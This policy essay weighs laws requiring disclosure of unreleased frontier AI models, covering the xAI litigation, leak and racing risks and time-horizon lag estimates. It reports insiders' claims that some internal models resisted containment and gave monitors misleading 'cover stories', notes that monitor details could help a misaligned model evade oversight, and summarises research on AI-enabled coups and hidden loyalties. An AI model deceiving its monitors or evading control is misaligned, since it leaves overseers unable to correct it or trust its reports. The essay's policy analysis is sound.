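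On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law's enforcement against xAI while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found the company's claims too abstract, according to PPC Land (2026). xAI had not said that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets.

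Courts can protect secrets that a company is understandably reluctant to describe in a lawsuit, and xAI itself cites cases in which they have done so for training data. Bernal's approach would also suit capability reports. A developer that wants to withhold a fact should have to identify it and explain how a rival could use it.

### Secrets that companies give to a government

xAI relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Pesticide makers had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell their products. Monsanto objected to the agency disclosing its data and using them to assess competitors' products.

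The Court agreed that trade secrets are property, but whether disclosing them was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets. Breaking that guarantee would be a taking, and the government would owe compensation. In 1978, Congress changed the law to allow the disclosure of health and safety data. A company that submitted data after that, in return for permission to sell a pesticide, could not reasonably expect secrecy. The same was true of data submitted before 1972, when the law did not guarantee confidentiality.

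A disclosure law for AI should therefore state from the start what will become public. If California promised to keep a report on Heron secret permanently and then published it a year later, the developer might have a good claim for compensation. The claim would be much weaker if the law had always provided for a short public notice after 60 days. The 1978 law also continued to protect most details of manufacturing processes. A similar division would work for AI, with developers reporting what a model can do but keeping their training methods secret. Developers do have a stronger case than Monsanto in one respect, because Monsanto received permission to sell its products in return for its data, while a company that keeps a model internal is not asking the government for anything.

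In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld an Oregon law closer to the AI proposals. The law requires drug makers to report information about certain medicines, including their costs and prices, and allows the state to publish trade secrets if it finds that doing so would serve the public interest. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the drug makers' association PhRMA (2026) complained that under this ruling its members could never bring a takings claim over their trade secrets. That is the losing side's reading of the ruling, and Oregon had not published any trade secrets.

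xAI says AB 2013 is harsher than Oregon's law because it has no procedure for marking information as confidential. That complaint would have less force against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which allow companies to redact trade secrets.

Confidential reports also need protection from public-records laws, which let anyone request documents from a government body. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An agency normally consults the company before releasing such material, and the company can sue to prevent the release. The requester can sue if the agency withholds too much. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without authorisation can face prosecution. The exemption only lets an agency refuse public requests, so Congress could still demand the document and a hacker could still steal it.

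### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, even when the government asks only for facts. xAI wants the courts to apply *strict scrutiny*, which would require California to have a compelling reason for the law and to fit the law closely to it. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, a substantial interest is enough, but the law must directly advance that interest and demand no more than necessary. California argues for an even more lenient test.

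Bernal reasoned that a law forcing a company to speak directly to the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that the data summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on this point. Evidence at trial might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California asks for more than it needs.

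X Corp., another of Musk's companies, had been more successful in challenging a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that the required reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the requirement was probably unconstitutional.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and the duty to publish remains in force in the meantime.

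Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling on trade secrets would probably threaten other laws less. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, thought xAI's chances were "probably pretty low". The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in New York or Illinois, although judges there might find them persuasive.

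### From training data to capabilities

xAI's own motion contains a good argument for capability reports. It contends that consumers care far more about how a model performs than about the data behind it, and that reports from developers or outside testers are more useful than lists of datasets. It also objects that AB 2013 does not require developers to warn the public about dangers.

A statement that Heron can break into well-protected networks does not reveal the data or methods that produced that ability. The ability might still qualify as a trade secret before release, since competitors do not know about it and could find the information valuable. But the developer would struggle to show that one sentence would let a rival build Heron.

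The free-speech argument could be a bigger problem for a public notice. Bernal treated the data summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose a product, and customers cannot choose Heron while it is internal. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny. The state could cite public safety, a stronger interest than informing shoppers, but it would have to explain why a confidential report would not be enough. It could answer that hospitals and power companies also need to prepare, and that voters cannot judge how officials respond to a danger unless they know about it.

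Requirements to report confidentially are easier to defend in court. Since the Oregon case, a requirement to report to a government faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if it compels a political or ideological statement, according to the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal. The results of a hacking test are not political or ideological statements. Legislators who want public notices would be wise to require them in a separate clause, so that the confidential reporting requirement survives if a court strikes that clause down.

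### Copying, theft and racing

Companies often conflate three possible harms of disclosure: rivals might copy their methods, thieves might learn what to steal, and other developers might speed up if they learn that a company is ahead. The table gives a rough judgement of how strong each objection is to three kinds of disclosure.

| Objection | Confidential report | Public summary after a delay | Bare public notice that a model crossed a threshold |
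|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would copy methods | Weak, unless the report describes methods and leaks | Moderate; depends on the detail | Very weak |
| Thieves would learn what to target | Moderate, because the government becomes a target too | Weak to moderate, if the company uses the delay to improve security | Moderate |
| Others would race | Weak, unless the news gets out | Moderate; weaker if rivals have caught up | Strong |

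In its appeal, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That is plausible, but a bare notice would not include any sources. A longer summary needs more care. Publishing that Heron scores 71% on a software engineering test would be safe, but publishing that it was trained on three million simulated attacks would give competitors something to try. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing sensitive figures only in normalised or summary form, and delaying disclosure of how an internal model relates to the company's other models. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report show that a company can publish a conclusion while withholding technical evidence, though readers then have to take more on trust.

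Methods can also reach rivals through departing employees. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had benefited this way. A judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

Foreign spies have good reason to steal an internal model. AI Frontiers noted in 2025 that training a frontier model already cost close to $1 billion and needed chips that export controls were meant to keep from America's adversaries. The think tank RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers, from stopping amateur hackers at level 1 to resisting the world's best at level 5. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2.

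Capable spies presumably watch all the leading developers already. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed their models, without the help of any public capability notice. But thieves could still learn from a notice which company to attack first, and when. Delaying the notice by 60 days would help only if the company used the time to strengthen its security, so a law could require it to do so. If the company still could not protect the model, officials might reasonably postpone the notice once, for a fixed period.

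Disclosing the details of safeguards is much more dangerous than the notice itself. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, from monitors and filters, which catch particular violations. A company can usually describe its alignment training without revealing a weakness, but a detailed account of a monitor could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it.

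Removing technical detail does very little to prevent a race, because the news alone can make rivals hurry. Heron's competitors might move chips and staff to hacking research as soon as they heard that it had crossed the threshold. Charnock and colleagues would share figures that might encourage racing only with regulators or with outside reviewers who have signed nondisclosure agreements, but they think the overall danger of a race is minimal.

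That may be too optimistic when one company has a long lead. But secrecy can also encourage racing, since competitors who do not know how far behind they are may assume the worst. These effects are hard to measure, and companies weaken their own objection when they advertise a lead to customers or investors. Delaying public disclosure seems the best compromise. If the public heard about Heron's April result in June, some rivals might have similar models by then, and the news would give them less reason to rush.

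### Leaks, hacks and misuse by governments

Reporting a secret to the government, even confidentially, creates another copy that can leak or be stolen. In July 2025, a staffer at the Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to AI Frontiers. Agencies that might receive AI reports have also had breaches. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China broke into Commerce Department email accounts, including Secretary Gina Raimondo's. In 2024, CISA disclosed that hackers had entered a system holding chemical plants' confidential security assessments, although it found no evidence that they had taken any data.

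AI companies have had breaches too, so sharing information with an agency adds a second place it could leak from. The damage would depend on what the agency held. A thief would learn from a one-page notice that Heron could break into networks, but might learn from the full safeguards report which harmful changes its monitor failed to catch.

Officials could therefore read the most sensitive pages on the company's premises and take away only their own conclusions. The company might later alter the originals, but the agency could detect changes by keeping a cryptographic hash of each document, like those Anthropic published for software flaws.

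Misuse is harder to prevent than theft, because officials need some freedom to act on what they read. They might pass a secret to a favoured company, use a report to punish a political opponent, or press a developer to hand over a hacking model for their own operations. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes these fears reasonable. A law could limit the use of reports to safety and security, record who opens each one, and bar those officials from joining a competitor for a year or two. The first limit would be hard to enforce, since a government can describe almost any use of a powerful model as a security matter. A short public notice would help, because outsiders would at least know that officials had received the report and could ask what they had done with it.

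## Unreleased models that proved theorems, and what a secret lead means for democracy

In the autumn of 2026, the public learned about the strongest internal models mainly from theorems, security incidents and anonymous employees. No disclosure law produced any of this evidence. It showed that developers had models well ahead of their products, but gave almost no indication of how far ahead. The size of the lead matters for democracy because it determines how outdated a law or public debate will be if it relies on released models.

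### Theorems as evidence

On 8 September, Willison (2026) reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI had used an unreleased model to settle a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. On 6 October, the company posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Mathematicians advising the company called the papers "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

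OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group stands for one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of them. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Outsiders can learn from these two figures how often the model succeeded and that success did not require enormous spending on each problem, neither of which they could learn from a single celebrated theorem.

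On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge shared millions of lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

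Such a proof sets a minimum for what the model can do, and outsiders can check it without access to the model. But they cannot see how many attempts failed or how much of the work a person did. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line" after months of joint work. This suggests the model did a great deal, but only Anthropic has the full records. Outsiders also cannot tell from a proof when the model first became capable of it.

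An earlier sign came in August, when Anthropic reported on an unreleased research version of Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. The model failed to prove it but showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. The November proof covered all of them. An official who followed this work could have seen that the company had an exceptional internal model, but not whether the same model produced both results.

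Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article on what proving a theorem might suggest about a model's more dangerous abilities. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a reward for success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A computer can also check whether a model has broken into a test network, so the theorems were a good reason to ask the companies about hacking. They are much weaker evidence of political judgement or the ability to run an organisation.

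Companies can also choose when to publish a theorem. According to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alpöge found the proof late on a Sunday night and asked Amodei about announcing it. Anthropic's share sale raised $81 billion that week, and Alpöge published the day after trading began. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), he called the timing "horrible" but said he could not bear to wait any longer. A five-day delay is short for a mathematical result, and the news would probably have pleased investors. Still, the public learned of one of the most striking AI results so far on a date that suited Alpöge and perhaps the share sale.

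### Incidents and insiders

A company has less control over news of a security incident, because the victim may discover it first. Mills writes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Such an incident shows that the company's controls failed, which a theorem cannot show.

Incidents are a poor way to track capabilities, though. The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October had begun in May. A well-guarded model may cause no incidents, and a model's misbehaviour may go unnoticed, so outsiders cannot tell what a few months without reported incidents means.

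Employees can describe models that their companies have not released. The sources who spoke to Mills for the 24 November article said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading "cover story". They also said that no internal model had yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

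The article draws on more than two dozen sources, so it is unlikely to reflect one person's grievance. But worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones, and "far more powerful" could mean almost anything. The article is most valuable for showing that staff disagree. Some think the control problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A company's report to a government would probably give only the official view, so an agency that read the article would have good reason to ask for dissenting views.

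### How quickly information goes out of date

None of these sources measures the lead, but a rough calculation can show how much a given delay matters. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If information about the best model is L months old, the best model now has a time horizon longer by a factor of

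M = 2^(L / 3.6)

For a three-month lag, L / 3.6 is 0.83, and 2^0.83 is about 1.8. The table also gives results for the seven-month doubling time that AI Frontiers cited in 2025 and for half the current doubling time.

| Age of the information | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
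| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model Heron sends officials a report on 30 June that is accurate that day. By the end of September, just before the next report, the company's best model would have a time horizon about 1.8 times as long as the one reported. If the company could take 40 days to file, the information would be more than four months old by the time the next report arrived, and the best model's time horizon would be 2.3 times as long as the one reported.

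An agency can allow for that if it knows the trend. The calculation is less reassuring when abilities jump suddenly. Extending a smooth curve could not have predicted Mythos Preview's leap in attacking Firefox, which is another reason to require a separate notice of any new dangerous ability.

Legislation is much slower. A committee might hear evidence about public models with a time horizon of 27 hours, the highest figure in METR's November results. If the law takes effect a year later, and the leading developer keeps its best model internal for three months before release, the committee's evidence will be 15 months behind the best internal model. The legislators would have discussed a system that can do about two-thirds of a week's work, but their law would apply to one with a time horizon 18 times as long, or about twelve weeks' work. Illinois's audits begin 18 months after the governor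 signed the law, and a lag of that length makes the time horizon 32 times as long.

A legislature could reasonably respond by putting the reporting duties in the law and leaving the tests to an agency. The law would set out who reports, to whom and how often, none of which depends much on how capable the models are. The agency could replace a benchmark when models start getting full marks on it.

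### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which recent evidence suggests may be too cautious. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If the forecast is right, the doubling time could shorten while a bill is still in committee. It could also lengthen if developers run short of chips or good ideas.

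The calculation also assumes that internal models follow the public trend, only earlier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, and METR publishes each estimate only after the model's release. If companies have been holding each new model back for longer than the last, internal progress has been faster than the public trend.

The trend seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the 3.6-month doubling time were off by 10%, time horizons would grow by a factor of between 8 and 13 in a year. The time horizons themselves were less certain and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The ratio between an old model's time horizon and a new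 one's is therefore more reliable than the claim that a model can do 27 hours of work.

However, a tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are barely harder for models. Outside that range, equal multiples of task length correspond more closely to equal steps in difficulty, so the formula suits today's models better than those of a few years ago.

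The most serious doubt is whether the trend applies to real work. METR's standard tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's daily job. When METR recently asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

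Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons (the length of tasks a model can complete) with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Naam had to convert scores on a general index into time horizons, which adds uncertainty, and some of the tasks staff give models may be impossible. But if real work improves more slowly than benchmarks, a year-old law will be less outdated than a factor of ten suggests.

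Anthropic could help settle the question, since it has reported the most dramatic acceleration. Naam calls it irresponsible that the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR saw more of Anthropic's data but could not publish most of what it found informative. The public is therefore least able to check the calculation for Anthropic, where the answer may matter most.

### The case that secret leads weaken democratic control

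Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026. METR had finished studying Anthropic on 29 October but didn't publish its findings until 5 November, and Anthropic gave notice on 10 November that it had crossed its research threshold. The only public hint before the vote was an investor filing on 2 November. Nothing suggests that anyone chose these dates because of the election, and AI research may not have changed many votes, but people who cared about the subject had to vote without the best evidence. At the rate METR gives, time horizons will grow about a hundredfold before the next congressional election.

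Legislators have the same difficulty. AI Frontiers described policymakers in 2025 as "flying blind", debating chatbots and deepfakes while companies developed more important systems internally. In March 2026, the White House published a hands-off policy framework while Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview. A government can still make good decisions with old information if it leaves room to change them, but a choice such as overriding state laws for three years is harder to correct.

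Secrecy also gives an advantage to the few people who have the better model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes an extreme case. People who seize power illegally have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, any of whom might refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group might be able to seize power without them.

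Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could hide such a loyalty inside a system that appears to serve everyone. A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A secret lead is a form of exclusive access, and it makes hidden loyalties harder to find because fewer outsiders can examine the model. They propose, among other remedies, sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups so that none has a monopoly.

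Stix and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They worry that a company using AI to build better AI could pull far ahead of everyone else and gain power without anyone outside noticing. That power could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

The evidence so far falls well short of these scenarios. Proving theorems does not show that a model can command soldiers or win a civil service's cooperation, and models are still weak at tasks that require judgement. An AI-enabled coup would also require physical force and a lot of computing power, both of which are hard to hide. The argument therefore supports early notice and outside checks better than any prediction about the next few years.

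A secret lead could also bring advantages in ordinary politics, short of a coup. A company with a much better model than its regulator's could use it to find gaps in a draft law, prepare for hearings or write thousands of tailored comments on a proposed rule. Officials with early access could gain a similar advantage over legislators and political opponents. Much of this would be legal. Legislators could take it into account if they knew that one side had such help, which is a modest but practical reason to tell them.

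Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, is most concerned that secrecy makes serious mistakes more likely. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he expects a company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at all cognitive work, to keep it secret at first from everyone except some of its staff and perhaps a few officials. That small group would have to judge whether the system's goals were safe, under heavy pressure to keep going. Many more scientists outside the group might spot an error, but they would not know there was anything to examine. The same group would control the system, so Kokotajlo regards secrecy as a danger to democracy as well as to safety.

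Experience in 2026 supports the part of Kokotajlo's argument about mistakes. Outside testers found weaknesses in safeguards that the companies had missed, but only because they had access. A public notice alone would let outsiders ask questions and propose tests, but not run them. The argument is therefore partly a case for giving more outside researchers access, which is more expensive for the company and increases the risk of theft.

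Even attentive outsiders can be wrong about internal progress. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project all moved their forecasts to 2027. They may have moved too far, but people who study the subject full-time changed their forecasts by more than a year because a company had let an evaluator see its internal data.

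People can support notices without sharing Kokotajlo's forecasts. In a 2024 article for *Time*, he and Dean Ball, a more sceptical policy analyst, proposed that developers tell the public when they first see a major new capability in a model under development. They disagreed about how much regulation AI needed but agreed that the public should have the facts to decide.

### Slow effects and supervised secrets

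Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a reason to worry less about a lead of a few months. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that gets a better model still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for errors. If that takes five years, the hospital's regulator loses little by hearing about the model three months late.

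This view is persuasive for schools, hospitals and most jobs. It fits Naam's data, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that it was no surprise that models fell short on open-ended tasks. It implies that a tenfold increase in time horizons would not change society tenfold in the year it took to pass a law.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument is less persuasive for hacking, because an attacker doesn't need the victim's organisation to adopt anything. Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within weeks. The argument may also fail inside AI developers, whose staff are unusually willing to reorganise their work around AI and can start using a model the same day they build it. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, though they do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence, and a power company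 can prepare better if it knows which threat is coming. Their argument is a good reason to limit urgent notices to the few abilities that can cause harm before institutions have time to adapt.

Another reply is that democracies already keep important secrets, such as intelligence operations and weapon designs. Voters elect legislators, some of whom supervise the secret work on their behalf. If that arrangement is acceptable for spies and nuclear weapons, confidential reports on AI could be acceptable too.

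The comparison is helpful, but it depends on more disclosure than AI companies now have to provide. Americans know that the CIA exists and roughly what it does. Congress votes on its budget, and the government is legally required to inform specific committees. The public knows much less about a private company's internal models. No federal law requires the company to tell a congressional committee about them, and Congress cannot cut the budget of a project that investors pay for. Applying the intelligence arrangement to AI would require a law that makes the existence of powerful internal models public and gives designated legislators a right to the details.

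Even then, secret oversight can leave voters without a say. In 1944, officials told a few congressional leaders about the atomic bomb project, while most members voted to fund it without knowing what it was. Decades later, the congressional intelligence committees knew for years that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, public pressure led Congress to pass a law within two years that ended the bulk collection.

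That history is a reason to favour a short public notice in addition to confidential reports. The secrecy around the bomb was easier to defend, because the country was at war and the enemy might have built one. A similar argument could justify delaying a notice about a model that a hostile country was trying to steal, but it could not justify leaving the public uninformed for years.

### If the best models never come out

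These problems would grow if developers stopped releasing their best models. Mills says people at Anthropic, at OpenAI and in the wider research community are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The companies might keep their strongest systems internal and let outsiders benefit from them only through products for business, science or mathematics.

There are good reasons to consider keeping a model internal. Criminals could not easily misuse a model that only a few hundred vetted employees could reach, and a company that doubts its safeguards should not sell the model. But as an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The model could still misbehave, help to train a flawed successor or attract thieves. Outsiders would also lose everything they now learn from a release.

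Much of the current disclosure system would also stop working, because the federal review and the public reports required by state laws both depend on a release. The states would still receive their confidential summaries.

Companies might also sell a model's output without selling access to the model. Suppose staff at Heron's developer run the model themselves and give customers only the finished code or designs. Since the customers never use Heron, the company could argue that it has not deployed the model and owes no public report under the state laws. But Heron would probably count as on the market under the EU's guidelines, so European officials could receive a full Model Report while California received a short summary.

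The public would also find it harder to follow AI progress. If developers stopped releasing their best models, METR's chart of public models would level off, just as it would if progress had slowed. Legislators might conclude that there was no hurry just when the gap between internal and public models was widening fastest. After a year at the current rate, a company's best internal model would have a time horizon ten times as long as that of the last model it released.

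Competition would limit the gap. If a rival six months behind kept releasing its models, the public could examine systems with about a third of the leader's time horizon. Developers also need revenue, and investors who have just paid $81 billion for Anthropic shares will expect it. Companies therefore seem unlikely to stop releasing models entirely. More plausibly, they will sell older or weaker models and keep the best for research. This would be harder to notice because new products would continue to appear.

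As a listed company, Anthropic will have to report regularly to its investors, and those reports may reveal some information about internal models. But securities law bases disclosure requirements on what matters to shareholders. A new hacking ability in a model that the company never plans to sell might matter a great deal to hospitals but barely affect the share price.

Governments could partly replace the information that releases now provide by having an independent evaluator test each developer's best internal model with the tests it uses for public ones. METR says that measuring a time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks, so the work is manageable. The evaluator could publish only the highest result across all the companies, after 60 days and without naming the developer. At the current rate of progress, the best internal model's time horizon would by then be about 1.5 times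 the published figure. Thieves and rivals could still guess the company because there are so few candidates, but they would learn nothing about how to build the model. Voters and legislators could see how far the best internal model was ahead of anything they could try, even if no company released another frontier model.
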